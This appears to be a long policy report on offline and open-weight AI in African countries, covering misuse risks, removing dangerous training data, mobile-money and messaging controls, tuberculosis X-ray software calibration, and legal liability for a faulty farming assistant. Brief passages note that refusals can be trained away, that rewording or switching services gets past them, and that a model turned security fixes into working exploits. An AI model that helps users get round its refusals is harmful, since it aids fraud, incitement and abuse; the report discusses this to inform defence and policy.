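### Political and ethnic incitement

Someone who wants to turn one community against another before a local election needs a believable rumour and people who will pass it on. A resident who knows the old land disputes and the local insults will usually write a better rumour than a small model, and the rumour may only need to be a paragraph long.

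A model helps more with volume, because it can write hundreds of versions of a false report, so that they seem to come from many independent witnesses, and translate them for neighbouring districts. A cloud provider could notice this pattern and close the account, but nobody would see it if the model ran on a laptop.

Cloud models don't reliably prevent this either. GPT-5.2 complied with about 12% of TukaBench's newly written harmful requests, some of them about regional conflict, and someone whose first request fails can reword it or try another service. An offline model that no longer refuses is more convenient, but the organiser still needs accounts, phone numbers and groups to spread what it writes, and these are probably harder to get than the text.

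### Sexual and intimate images

Offline models seem to add the most harm when someone wants to make fake sexual images of a real person. A man who wants to humiliate a former girlfriend may have ordinary photos of her from social media. Making a convincing sexual image from them by hand takes skill and time, and asking someone else to do it creates a witness. A reputable cloud service should refuse, and its records could identify him. With an image model on his own laptop, he needs little skill, leaves no record with a company and can keep trying until the result looks real.

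One image can also do great harm. A scammer needs many victims to make money and someone inciting violence needs an audience, but this man may need to send the picture only to her father or her employer. He might just threaten to send it. No platform could then detect the image, and she may be too ashamed or frightened to tell the police.

Local image models need more computing power than the smallest text models, so at present the danger comes more from laptops than from the cheapest phones. But an abuser in a city can make an image and send it to the victim's village.

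### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers have the most control over misuse before they release a model. They can, for example, leave dangerous material out of the training data.

Keeping harmful knowledge out of a model protects its copies better than a filter does, because anyone who copies only the weights leaves the filter behind. Refusals are part of the weights, but further training can weaken them, and the knowledge usually remains. If the model never learned the knowledge, every copy lacks it too. Adding it back would require finding suitable material and training the model on it, which is more work than deleting a filter.

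Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before it published the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The company then compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
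| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only 9.5 percentage points, or about a sixth, of the 57.2-point gain that the new version would otherwise have made over its predecessor. The older model was not harmless either. On a different set of hacking tasks, NIST, the American standards agency, found that Kimi K3 outperformed the open-weight model that had been the most capable at cyberattacks in June 2026.

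The released version probably kept so much hacking skill because hacking depends heavily on general programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, close to the 66.4% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A model that can find and repair a fault in a program has much of the skill needed to exploit one. An attacker who finds Moonshot's model too limited could switch to DeepSeek's, so limits set by one company have little effect unless its rivals set them too.

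Leaving data out of training would work much better against some of the three kinds of misuse above than against others. A model that can write a warm, persuasive letter can write a scam, and there is no separate body of scam knowledge to remove. Removing ethnic insults would make incitement slightly harder to write, but it would also make the model worse at helping moderators recognise hate speech. The method is most promising for sexual images, which a developer can leave out of an image model's training without taking away anything most honest users need.

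Outsiders also can't easily check what a developer left out of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full account of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. A regulator in Nairobi would have to test the finished model or rely on the developer's claims.

### Stopping the harm after the model has done its part

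Most of these crimes still depend on systems that a company or government controls. Scam money goes through mobile money accounts, and rumours spread through messaging platforms. Controls on those systems work whether the criminal used an AI model on a phone, a cloud service or no AI at all.

Withdrawal limits show why this matters. Unless a gang can spend stolen money in some other way, its income has a ceiling:

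daily takings ≤ number of accounts × daily withdrawal limit

With 20 accounts and a daily withdrawal limit of $50 on each, a gang can take out $1,000 a day. If the average victim loses $25, the gang reaches that total with 40 victims. If an AI model finds it 400 victims a day, it can't withdraw any more cash without more accounts, and it needs 200 to withdraw everything. Better AI therefore makes false identities and borrowed accounts more valuable, and providers should expect more attempts to get them. Lower limits would also hurt traders who have to pay for stock in cash, so they best suit new accounts and those whose owners are poorly identified.

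A provider can make SIM registration more useful to investigators by linking complaints about the same account. The police are unlikely to investigate one loss of $25, but 40 such losses add up to $1,000 and point to a single suspect.

Messaging platforms can limit how messages spread without reading them. Suppose a rumour starts in one group, and one member of every group it reaches forwards it to five new ones. After four rounds it has reached 781 groups, counting the first. If the platform lets each person forward it to only two groups, the rumour reaches 31. The same rule would slow a flood warning, so a platform might exempt recognised emergency services. A model weakens the rule by rewriting the rumour so that each copy looks like a new message. The platform would then also have to limit how many groups a new account can write to in a day.

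A platform can remove a sexual image and block further copies, but someone has to report it first. The victim needs a reporting form in her own language and staff who answer within hours, since the image may have reached everyone she knows by the next day. Her case also depends heavily on the police, who may be able to prove who made the picture if they can preserve the messages and examine a laptop. Officers who blame her for the original photos will discourage other women from coming forward.

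Limited police capacity is a serious weakness in this approach. Stolen money can leave an account within minutes, while a district officer may need days to get records from a provider in the capital. Providers should therefore run their own fraud lines that can freeze an account at once, and leave the slower work of finding the gang to the police. Some of the money that governments and donors plan to spend on AI oversight might prevent more harm if it paid for fraud investigators.

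Organisations can also make themselves harder to attack. Martin reports that the software behind the recent AI attacks is easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that this may change. But small lenders and clinics often have nobody watching for it. People with old phones are also at risk. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, an open model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. A phone that gets its patches months late would be exposed for much longer, even if its owner never uses AI.

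### Should African countries want open weights?

The first argument for open weights is that they widen access to AI. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres that large providers rent out, and 30 of them offer the chips that AI needs, according to figures cited by Gomes. Organisations elsewhere can download a trained model and run a small version on the computers they have. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease by phone without a signal, and argues that such users could not have rented the AI they now own. Crane AI Labs could adapt Google's Gemma model to Swahili without waiting for Google to do so.

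Open weights also let local researchers look for faults that a foreign company would miss. An early 2025 essay from Brookings, an American think tank, argues that African researchers are well placed to test models in many languages and local settings. One of them, Sienka Dounia, described meeting scepticism when he asked developers for access to their models, a request that open weights would make unnecessary.

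One argument against releasing open models is that nobody can take a release back. Britain's AI Security Institute warns that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reports. Companies also decide to release models far from many of the people affected. A company in Beijing or Seattle weighs the benefits of a release that may harm a mobile money customer in Kisumu.

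The independence that open weights offer is incomplete too. Brookings points out that a model's developers alone decide what to share and can stop sharing, as OpenAI did after its early years. Many African developers also lack the hardware to fully use the models they download. Brookings cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform, in which 1% had AI chips on their own premises and 4% paid for them in the cloud. The other 95% relied on ordinary laptops or free online tools. In Kenya, one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, cost 75% of a year's average income per person.

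A ban on open-weight models by one African government would do little to prevent misuse. Gomes argues that no single country can contain files that people can easily copy across borders, and he accepts that the benefits and dangers of open weights are inseparable. Gangs that clone voices would ignore the ban, though a start-up building a Luganda farming assistant would probably obey it.

For most small text models, the benefits of openness seem clearly greater than the risks. A local team can afford to adapt them, and they add little to what a scammer can already do. The case for openness is much weaker for a model with 3 trillion parameters, which few African organisations could run but which a well-funded criminal group could use against them from anywhere. Developers of such models could give African researchers early access through the cloud and publish the weights only after those researchers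 have tested for local harms. Size is a poor guide to the risk of voice and image models, however, because even a small one can be used to imitate a son's voice or make images that humiliate a woman. Their developers should do the same kind of testing before release, even when the model would fit on a phone.

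## Tuberculosis X-ray software: a field record of offline medical AI

Tuberculosis programmes have used AI for years in places with few doctors, so they already test it on local patients. Their software checks chest X-rays for signs of the disease, often on portable equipment without an internet connection. Researchers in several countries have compared its results with laboratory tests, so its performance is much better documented publicly than that of any offline chatbot.

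Tuberculosis is curable, but programmes missed about 3.1 million of the 10.6 million people who fell ill with it in 2022. Many of them don't seem ill. In surveys in Africa and Asia, 40% to 79% of people with infectious tuberculosis did not report the usual symptoms, such as a long-lasting cough (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, 2025). An X-ray can reveal the disease in these people, but the countries with the most tuberculosis have few radiologists to read the images.

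### From an X-ray to a laboratory test

A health worker takes a digital X-ray and loads it into the software, which scores it, usually from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1. A higher score means the lungs look more like those of people with tuberculosis. The tuberculosis programme chooses a threshold, and anyone who scores above it gives a sputum sample for the laboratory test needed to confirm the disease.

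Tuberculosis X-ray software doesn't need the internet. *Economic analysis of different throughput scenarios and implementation strategies of computer-aided detection* covers four commercial products, all of which can run on a local box or console. PATH's *Diagnosing TB earlier with AI-enabled X-rays* describes a portable X-ray machine at Hamisi Sub-County Hospital in western Kenya that uses AI to flag possible cases within minutes.

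The choice of threshold depends on two measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly leaves alone. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity:

missed cases = ill people × (1 − sensitivity)

unnecessary tests = people without the disease × (1 − specificity)

Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, measured both in South Africa. For version 7 of CAD4TB, made by the Dutch company Delft Imaging, a threshold of 3 out of 100 gave 89.9% sensitivity and 55.7% specificity. A threshold of 12 gave 81.0% and 70.6%. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, 2% of whom are ill:

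| | Threshold 3 | Threshold 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 18 | 16 |
| Ill people missed | 2 | 4 |
| People without tuberculosis flagged | 434 | 288 |
| Laboratory tests needed | 452 | 304 |

With the lower threshold, a programme finds about two more ill people but runs 146 more unnecessary tests. If each test costs $10, finding each extra case costs roughly $800. A programme with plenty of tests might accept this, while one whose laboratory can handle only 300 samples from each camp would have little choice but to use the higher threshold.

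The software would probably be somewhat less accurate in practice. The South African survey did not give laboratory tests to people who had neither symptoms nor an abnormal X-ray, so some ill people are missing from the data. Qin and colleagues therefore think their figures overstate the software's accuracy in the general population.

### How accurate is the software?

The best products can do better than radiologists. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) tested CAD4TB and qXR, from the Indian company Qure.ai, on X-rays of 12,890 people with symptoms in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Of these people, 4,308 had tuberculosis. Local radiologists flagged 88.2% of the people with tuberculosis and correctly cleared 62.8% of the others. At thresholds that flagged about the same share of people with tuberculosis, the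 newer version of each product correctly cleared at least 76% of the others.

The South African study compared 12 products on X-rays from 774 people, 258 of whom had tuberculosis. The World Health Organization (WHO) had set a target of at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The South Korean product Lunit came closest, with 89.5% and 70.2%. RADIFY, from a South African company, did worst. At its most sensitive setting, it flagged 82.6% of people with tuberculosis and cleared only 32.5% of the others, which would mean about 660 unnecessary tests per 1,000 people screened. Another South African company sold one of the best products, so buying locally doesn't guarantee good or bad results.

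Accuracy also varies widely between groups of patients, which an average doesn't show. Old tuberculosis leaves scars that can look like new disease. At a threshold of 0.5, qXR correctly cleared 87.3% of South Africans who had never had tuberculosis but only 37.3% of those who had. Most products also did worse with people aged 55 or over. Results were generally lower for people with HIV too, but the sample was too small to show whether that difference was real.

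*Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* found that six products matched an expert human reader, but the accuracy of some products varied with the X-ray machine. A clinic that replaces its machine may therefore need to retest its software, even if the software hasn't changed.

### Missed cases leave no record

Routine screening programmes provide much less evidence than these studies did, because they test only the people the software flags. The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) describes one that used Qure.ai's software in Delhi's slums. Between July 2025 and March 2026, it screened 168,568 people and flagged 18,377. Of those flagged, 16,866 completed a laboratory test, which confirmed tuberculosis in 877. The other 1,511 probably included about 80 more cases, if they had the disease at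 the same rate.

These figures show how many tests were unnecessary, but not how many ill people the software missed. Leaving aside the people who skipped their test, 877 confirmed cases would mean about 97 missed cases if sensitivity was 90% and about 490 if it was 64%, and the programme's records would look the same in both cases.

Testing a random sample of people with low scores would help settle this. If the Delhi programme had tested 3,000 of them, it would have expected to find about two cases if the software's sensitivity was 90%, and about ten if it was 64%. These tests would have added 18% to its laboratory work. That is a lot of extra work to test people who are almost all well, but a programme could do it once when it starts using a product and again after a major update.

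### Why an update can make an old threshold wrong

The score is not a probability, so a score of 30 doesn't mean a 30% chance of tuberculosis. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against the disease, warns that the same score from two products doesn't indicate the same risk. When a developer retrains the software on new images, the whole range of scores can shift.

Suppose a new version halved every score. It would still rank patients in the same order, so it would be just as good at telling ill people from healthy ones. But a clinic that kept its threshold at 40 would send home a patient whose score had dropped from 60 to 30.

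In *CAD4TB software updates*, Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) ran three successive versions of the CAD4TB software on X-rays from 9,912 people in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, 99 of whom had confirmed tuberculosis. The versions ranked patients about equally well, but the median score fell from 35 in version 6 to 11 in version 7.

| Version | People sent for a test at threshold 40 | Confirmed cases missed at threshold 40 | Threshold that roughly matches a radiologist's sensitivity |
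|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.0% | 20 of 99 | 40 |
| 6 | 45.9% | 11 of 99 | 47 |
| 7 | 10.3% | 33 of 99 | 20 |

A programme that upgraded from version 6 to version 7 without changing its threshold would have missed three times as many cases. Its managers might have welcomed the change at first, because the laboratory would have had far fewer samples to test.

Software updates can also raise scores. Codlin and colleagues compared two versions of Lunit on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, Viet Nam, 280 of whom had tuberculosis. At the old threshold of 0.217, the new version would have required 570 more tests, an increase of 36.4%, and found 17 more cases. At a threshold of 0.480, it found as many cases as the old version had, with slightly more tests. The update would therefore have brought this programme little benefit at either threshold.

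The same threshold can also perform differently in different places. At a threshold of 50, version 7 of CAD4TB flagged 89.9% of ill people in Dhaka but only 64.0% in the South African survey. One likely reason is that everyone in the Dhaka sample had symptoms, whereas more than half of the ill South Africans had none, and early disease is harder to see on an X-ray.

Being offline protects a clinic from some of this. As Qin and colleagues note, developers roll out new versions to users worldwide automatically, so a connected clinic's threshold could become wrong overnight. An offline device keeps the same version until someone brings a new one. That person then has to change the threshold too, and a signed update could help by requiring a new threshold before the software accepts another patient.

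### How a programme finds its own threshold

The most careful way to find a threshold is to screen people without relying on the software, give them laboratory tests, and then see which threshold would have worked best. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* is a toolkit for doing this. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a programme needs this many confirmed cases:

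n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

If 2% of people are ill, finding 138 cases requires testing about 6,900 people. A national programme could do this occasionally, but a district hospital could not repeat it for every annual update.

Médecins Sans Frontières used a cheaper method in Tondo, a poor and crowded part of Manila. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes how the team first set CAD4TB's threshold at 25, because on earlier data this would have sent 35% of people for tests, the same share as the radiologists had. After two weeks the rate reached 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later the team raised it again, to 32, and fewer than 25% of people then needed a test. The programme screened 14,739 people in about a year and found 633 cases.

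This approach is practical and kept the laboratory's workload under control. But the share of screened people with confirmed tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2% after the last change. Perhaps fewer ill people came to be screened, or the higher threshold missed about seven cases per thousand people screened. The team could see unnecessary tests but not missed cases, so a programme that adjusts its threshold this way will tend to raise it too far.

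After an update, the best compromise seems to be testing the software on a stored collection of local X-rays with known laboratory results. A clinic can run the new version on the whole collection overnight, without a connection, and pick the threshold that restores the old sensitivity. The collection needs to include X-rays from people with low scores, and somebody has to add new cases as patients and X-ray machines change. A ministry could keep one collection for each region and share the resulting thresholds with smaller clinics.

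### Who checked what

Several bodies oversee this software, and each checks something different. Medical-device regulators usually come first, reviewing a maker's evidence and quality controls for a stated use. The four products in the economic analysis came from the Netherlands, South Korea, India and China, and all had European certification.

A regulator with few staff can use another authority's review instead of repeating it, a practice called reliance. WHO drew on a review by Singapore's regulator when it approved a laboratory test for tuberculosis in 2024, according to MLO's *WHO announces first prequalification of a tuberculosis diagnostic test* (2024). Reliance saves scarce experts' time and works well for a laboratory test that rarely changes. It is riskier for software, because approval of version 6 in Europe doesn't show how version 7 will perform in Malawi.

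WHO (2021) made a conditional recommendation that programmes may use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. It rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The recommendation relied on three evaluations whose results WHO could not combine, so its *Summary of the evidence and rationale* gives ranges for accuracy instead of a single figure.

The makers of all three products behind that recommendation later released new versions, and competitors entered the market. In 2024 WHO invited companies to submit their software for independent testing by FIND, a Geneva organisation that evaluates diagnostics. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that WHO approved six products in June 2025. For WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), FIND analysed screening in communities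 and in health facilities separately, which makes sense given how differently CAD4TB performed in Dhaka and South Africa. The 2021 recommendation remains in force, and WHO (2025) still lists it as conditional.

This testing was an improvement, but four years is a long gap for software like CAD4TB, which gets a new version every year. WHO (2024) has also drafted a specification for more continuous checks. It would require makers to list every earlier version, explain what changed, and report incidents and recalls. WHO could then audit approved products and remove those that fall short. Ministries and programme managers would have to find out whether a product improves care in their clinics.

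Purchasing bodies have influence too, because many programmes buy with donors' money. In September 2021 the Stop TB Partnership's Global Drug Facility offered CAD4TB and the Chinese product InferRead in its purchasing catalogue. Both came with a permanent licence and no limit on the number of X-rays. A permanent licence suits a remote clinic because the software won't stop working when a payment is late. But InferRead was not one of the three products WHO had reviewed, so a catalogue listing did not imply WHO's backing.

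| Who checks | What they look at | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator in the maker's main market | Evidence and quality controls for a stated use | Accuracy among patients elsewhere |
| Smaller regulator that relies on it | Whether a trusted authority has approved the product | Local differences and newer versions |
| WHO | Accuracy of competing products on the same test | Versions released after the test |
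| Purchasing body | Price, licence and eligibility | The threshold that each clinic uses |
| Tuberculosis programme | Numbers flagged, tested and confirmed | Ill people with low scores |

None of these bodies reliably catches a change in scores before it affects patients. Fehr and colleagues point out that developers treat the differences between versions as trade secrets, and they want regulators to require disclosure. This seems a modest request, since a company could publish how scores shifted on a standard set of X-rays without revealing how its software works. A clinic could then tell whether it needed to recalibrate.

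### When there is no score to check

A language model for health workers is much harder to check than tuberculosis X-ray software. If a nurse describes a feverish child, the model may suggest a diagnosis, a test, a medicine and a dose, and any of them could be wrong. A laboratory test can settle whether a patient has tuberculosis, but two good doctors may disagree about the best advice for that child.

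Errors also reach patients more directly. When X-ray software wrongly flags someone, the laboratory test normally corrects the mistake before treatment starts, but a nurse who trusts a wrong dose may give it within minutes.

Updates to a language model also take much more work to test than updates to X-ray software. A clinic can run new X-ray software on stored images and count the errors automatically. It can also run stored questions through a new language model, but clinicians then have to read the answers. Suppose an assistant covers 60 medicines for five weight groups in three languages, and testers word each question in four ways. That makes 3,600 answers, or 120 hours of reading at two minutes each.

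Device approval also fits language models poorly. Regulators and WHO assess X-ray software for a narrow use, reading plain chest X-rays of people aged 15 or over. A health ministry can define an assistant's intended use just as narrowly, but nurses will still ask it about snakebites, their own back pain and children younger than any in the tests.

Recent studies of these assistants are somewhat encouraging, though the strongest results come from cloud-based systems. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, published a study of 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a cloud-based assistant that reviewed their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Both organisations had an interest in a good result, and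 fewer errors don't necessarily mean that more patients recovered. The results also don't indicate how a model small enough to run on a cheap phone would perform.

HelpMum's Nigerian assistant runs offline and did well when clinicians reviewed its answers, but that review couldn't show whether the assistant improves care. To find out, HelpMum would need to compare clinics that use it with clinics that don't, as the Nairobi study did with clinicians.

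Developers could make part of an assistant as easy to test as X-ray software. For a sick child, the most urgent decision is often whether to send her to hospital. The app could require the model to choose "refer today" or "treat here" before giving any other advice. Testers could then write 500 cases, including 100 that need hospital care, and have clinicians agree on the right choice for each. If the model missed 8 of the 100 and wrongly referred 60 of the other 400, its sensitivity would be 92% and its specificity 85%. A ministry could repeat this test automatically after every update, and in every language once translators had prepared the cases.

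Written cases are tidier than real patients, and a nurse may overlook the sign that matters most. The ministry would still need to follow some real children, including those the model assigned to treatment at the clinic. Clinicians would also have to read the rest of the advice, so a cautious ministry could start by using the model only for the referral decision and show approved text for everything else.

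## Who answers for harm, and under which law

Even an assistant that passes every test will sometimes give bad advice, and people who follow it may lose money or damage their health. Suppose Nafula, who grows beans in western Kenya, asks an offline assistant how much weedkiller to mix into her 20-litre sprayer. The right amount is 20 ml, but the assistant recommends 200 ml, and the spray kills a crop worth 60,000 shillings (about $465).

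Several groups contributed to that answer. A foreign company trained a 1-billion-parameter model and published its weights. Volunteers fine-tuned it on farming conversations in Swahili, and a start-up in Nairobi compressed the fine-tuned model and built it into an app that keeps no log. A charity chose the app for its farming programme, and one of its field workers copied it onto Nafula's phone from a memory card.

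### What Nafula would have to prove

Kenya has no dedicated AI law (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). Nafula would therefore probably sue for negligence, a part of English judge-made law that Kenya, Nigeria and India all inherited. She would have to show that someone owed her a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused her loss. The court would ask whether each point is more likely true than false.

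Without a log, her testimony is the main evidence that the assistant recommended 200 ml. Her son may have heard the reply, and the nearly empty bottle would support her account of how much she used.

Unlike the user of a cloud service, Nafula still has the model that gave the answer on her phone, so an expert can ask it the same question again. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the wrong dose may appear in only some replies. By the rule of three, 150 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing an error that appears in 2% of replies, and a phone like the one Shekar and colleagues tested could complete them in about ten minutes. Reproducing the error wouldn't prove that Nafula received it, but it would make her account much easier to believe. An update could destroy this evidence by replacing the model, so the start-up should keep a copy of every version it releases.

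The expert could also test earlier versions to find out where the error came from. Suppose the results look like this:

| Version | Replies with the wrong dose, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The original open-weight model | 2 |
| After the volunteers' fine-tuning | 31 |
| The compressed copy in the app | 33 |

The volunteers' training examples would then be the likely cause. But the start-up could have found the error by asking its own app about a common weedkiller, so it would have trouble showing that it took reasonable care.

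It is easier to determine who is responsible for a harmful answer when the assistant answers from reference documents. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that investigators can trace the evidence behind an answer to identifiable, versioned documents. If the assistant wrongly answered 200 ml instead of 20 ml, the publisher made the mistake if the signed document gave 200 ml, and the model made it if the document gave 20 ml.

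If the bottle's label gave the right dose in a language Nafula reads, the court might find her partly at fault and reduce her compensation. This argument would help the charity less if its field worker had told her to trust the app.

### Whom could she sue?

| Party | What it should probably have done | Could a Kenyan court reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model developer | Warned users about known weaknesses | With difficulty, if it has no office or property in Kenya |
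| Volunteers | Checked their training examples | Rarely; some use pseudonyms and live abroad |
| Start-up | Tested the finished app on common farming questions | Yes, but it may have little money |
| Phone maker | Sold a phone that works as described | Perhaps, through a local distributor |
| Charity | Chosen a tested app and explained its limits | Yes |
| Field worker | Followed his training when he showed her the app | Yes, but he probably can't pay |

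The start-up and the charity are the most promising defendants. The start-up offered the app under its own name for this kind of question. The charity chose it for farmers who had little means of judging it themselves. If the field worker is an employee, the charity would normally answer for his mistakes at work, much as a mobile money provider answers for its agents. The charity's responsibility is less certain if he is an unpaid volunteer.

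The phone maker has a good defence, since it neither supplied nor recommended the assistant app. It would lose that defence if it had installed the app at the factory and advertised it to farmers.

Kenyan courts are willing to hear claims against foreign technology companies. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear a case about whether Facebook's algorithm had spread incitement during the war in Ethiopia. But Facebook's owner, Meta, does business in Kenya, whereas a company that only posts a model on a hosting site may have no assets in the country for a court to seize. Nafula would then have to enforce the judgment in California or China, which would cost far more than 60,000 shillings.

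A claim against the start-up or the charity would be much cheaper. Kenya's Small Claims Court handles cases worth up to 1 million shillings, is supposed to decide them within 60 days and doesn't have to follow all the usual rules of evidence. Nafula would still need the expert, who might charge more than her crop was worth. A farmers' group with twenty similar cases could share the fee.

### What the model's licence changes

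A model's licence sets the terms on which other people may use its weights, and it usually shifts responsibility from the developer to those who use or distribute the model. The Apache License 2.0, which many open-weight models use, permits almost any use but supplies the work "as is", excluding warranties and most liability as far as the law allows. A start-up can offer its customers a warranty, but it must then protect the original developers against claims arising from it.

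Some licences go further, such as Meta's for Llama 3.2, which requires anyone who uses or distributes the model to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over that use. If the assistant were built on Llama and Nafula somehow won a case against Meta, Meta could try to recover the money from the Nairobi start-up.

Nafula never agreed to these terms, so they don't directly take away her right to sue for negligence. They mainly stop the start-up from passing the cost back to the company that trained the model.

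Licences can also forbid certain uses. Google's terms for Gemma 3 bar the unlicensed practice of medicine or law, and require anyone who passes the model on to pass on the restrictions. Google also reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", though it cannot remotely stop a copy that runs offline. Alibaba released the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which did well on the Raspberry Pi, under a research licence that excludes commercial use. A start-up could therefore break the licence by choosing the size that works best.

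These restrictions are useful against a known company that wants to protect its reputation. They help Nafula very little, because normally only the licensor can enforce them, and a developer that can't see how people use its model will seldom learn of a breach.

### What European law does for a Kenyan farmer

The foreign company probably offers its model in Europe too, so it may have duties under the EU AI Act. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, and its provider is the organisation that puts it on the European market under its own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the rules also apply to providers outside Europe, including those that only offer their model for download.

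Providers must normally write technical documentation for the authorities and for firms that build on the model, and providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. An open-source provider can be exempt from these requirements if it publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

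According to PPC Land, a trade news site, a downloadable model loses the exemption if its developer charges for commercial use or collects personal data in return for access, unless it collects the data strictly for security.

The exemption makes sense for small open-source projects, but it removes the requirement for the document that Nafula's start-up most needed. A description of the model's limits, written for firms that build on it, might have warned the start-up not to rely on the model for doses.

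The Act also exempts most people who modify a model. The Commission treats a modifier as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. A standard estimate of that computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Suppose the company trained its 1-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, using about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. That is just above 10²³, the level at which the Commission generally presumes that a model is general-purpose, and about 1% of 10²⁵, where the strictest duties begin and the open-source exemption ends. If the volunteers fine-tuned it on 50 million tokens, they used about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 1/400,000 of the original training compute. They would have needed nearly 7 trillion tokens to become a provider.

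The amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to this kind of danger, since a few bad training examples could teach a model the wrong dose. But a much lower computation threshold would put legal duties on thousands of hobbyists. Ansari cites an argument that governments should start with duties on the original developers and voluntary guidance for those who adapt their models, and regulate the adapters directly only later. He also cites a criticism that the Act leaves largely unsettled who is responsible for harm further down the chain.

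The Act's most demanding rules, which cover high-risk systems, do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that these amendments are in force.

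Even after those dates, the high-risk rules probably wouldn't cover a farming assistant. The stand-alone category includes fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Farm advice is not on the Act's list. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that duties such as record-keeping and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. A European farmer using the same app would therefore have no right to a log either.

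The Act can apply to a foreign firm if people in the EU use its system's output, but the Nairobi start-up serves only Kenyans. Nafula benefits indirectly, since anyone in Kenya can read the training summary a developer publishes for Europe.

Europe's new product liability directive looks more useful, because it treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence. It covers products that reach the European market after 9 December 2026. But it excludes free software supplied outside any commercial activity. It also excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, which would probably include a crop grown for sale. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

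### Kenya's stalled bill

Kenya came close to passing a law that would have covered Nafula's assistant. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) describes a Senate bill that classed AI used in agriculture as high-risk. Providers and deployers of such systems would have had to assess the risks before release, reduce them, and keep their datasets and documentation. Deploying a high-risk system without the assessment would have been a crime punishable by a fine of up to 5 million shillings, two years in prison, or both.

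The bill would have punished the charity or the start-up without compensating Nafula. In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi, Latif (2026) objects that the bill created obligations but no right to sue for damages. She also objects that a Kenyan organisation would answer for errors in a foreign model, while the company that built the model had no duty under the bill. She points to South Korea as a better example, because its AI law, which took effect in January 2026, puts duties on foreign operators when Koreans use their services. Such duties would be harder to apply to Nafula's assistant, because there is no continuing service to regulate after the download.

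The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October 2026 because it considered the penalties too harsh and the duties too heavy for a young industry. Ngugi thinks the concern is reasonable, since Kenya's AI sector is mostly start-ups that adapt open-source tools on thin margins. *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in December the committee recommended that the Senate shelve the bill and wait for a national policy. Pressure for a law remains, and in February the High Court issued an order on an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatens fundamental rights, iAfrica reports.

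### The same loss in Nigeria, Rwanda or India

| Country | AI law | Would consumer law cover a free app? | Data-protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | None; a Senate committee has rejected the 2026 bill | Doubtful; the guarantee of quality in the 2012 act covers supply for payment | Act of 2019 |
| Nigeria | A bill, still unfinished in July 2026 | Perhaps; the 2018 act makes suppliers liable for defective goods and services, but a charity may argue that it isn't a business | Act of 2023 |
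| Rwanda | A national policy | Uncertain; the 2012 law predates such apps | Law of 2021 |
| India | Guidelines issued in November 2025 | Probably not; the 2019 act excludes free services | Act of 2023 |

The consumer laws have a gap for free services, and offline AI is likely to reach poor users through charities, which usually don't charge. In India, for example, the Consumer Protection Act lets buyers seek compensation cheaply through special commissions, but someone who received the same faulty assistance free would normally have to go to an ordinary court. Legislators could close this gap with a short amendment covering digital services that an organisation supplies to the public, whether or not the user pays.

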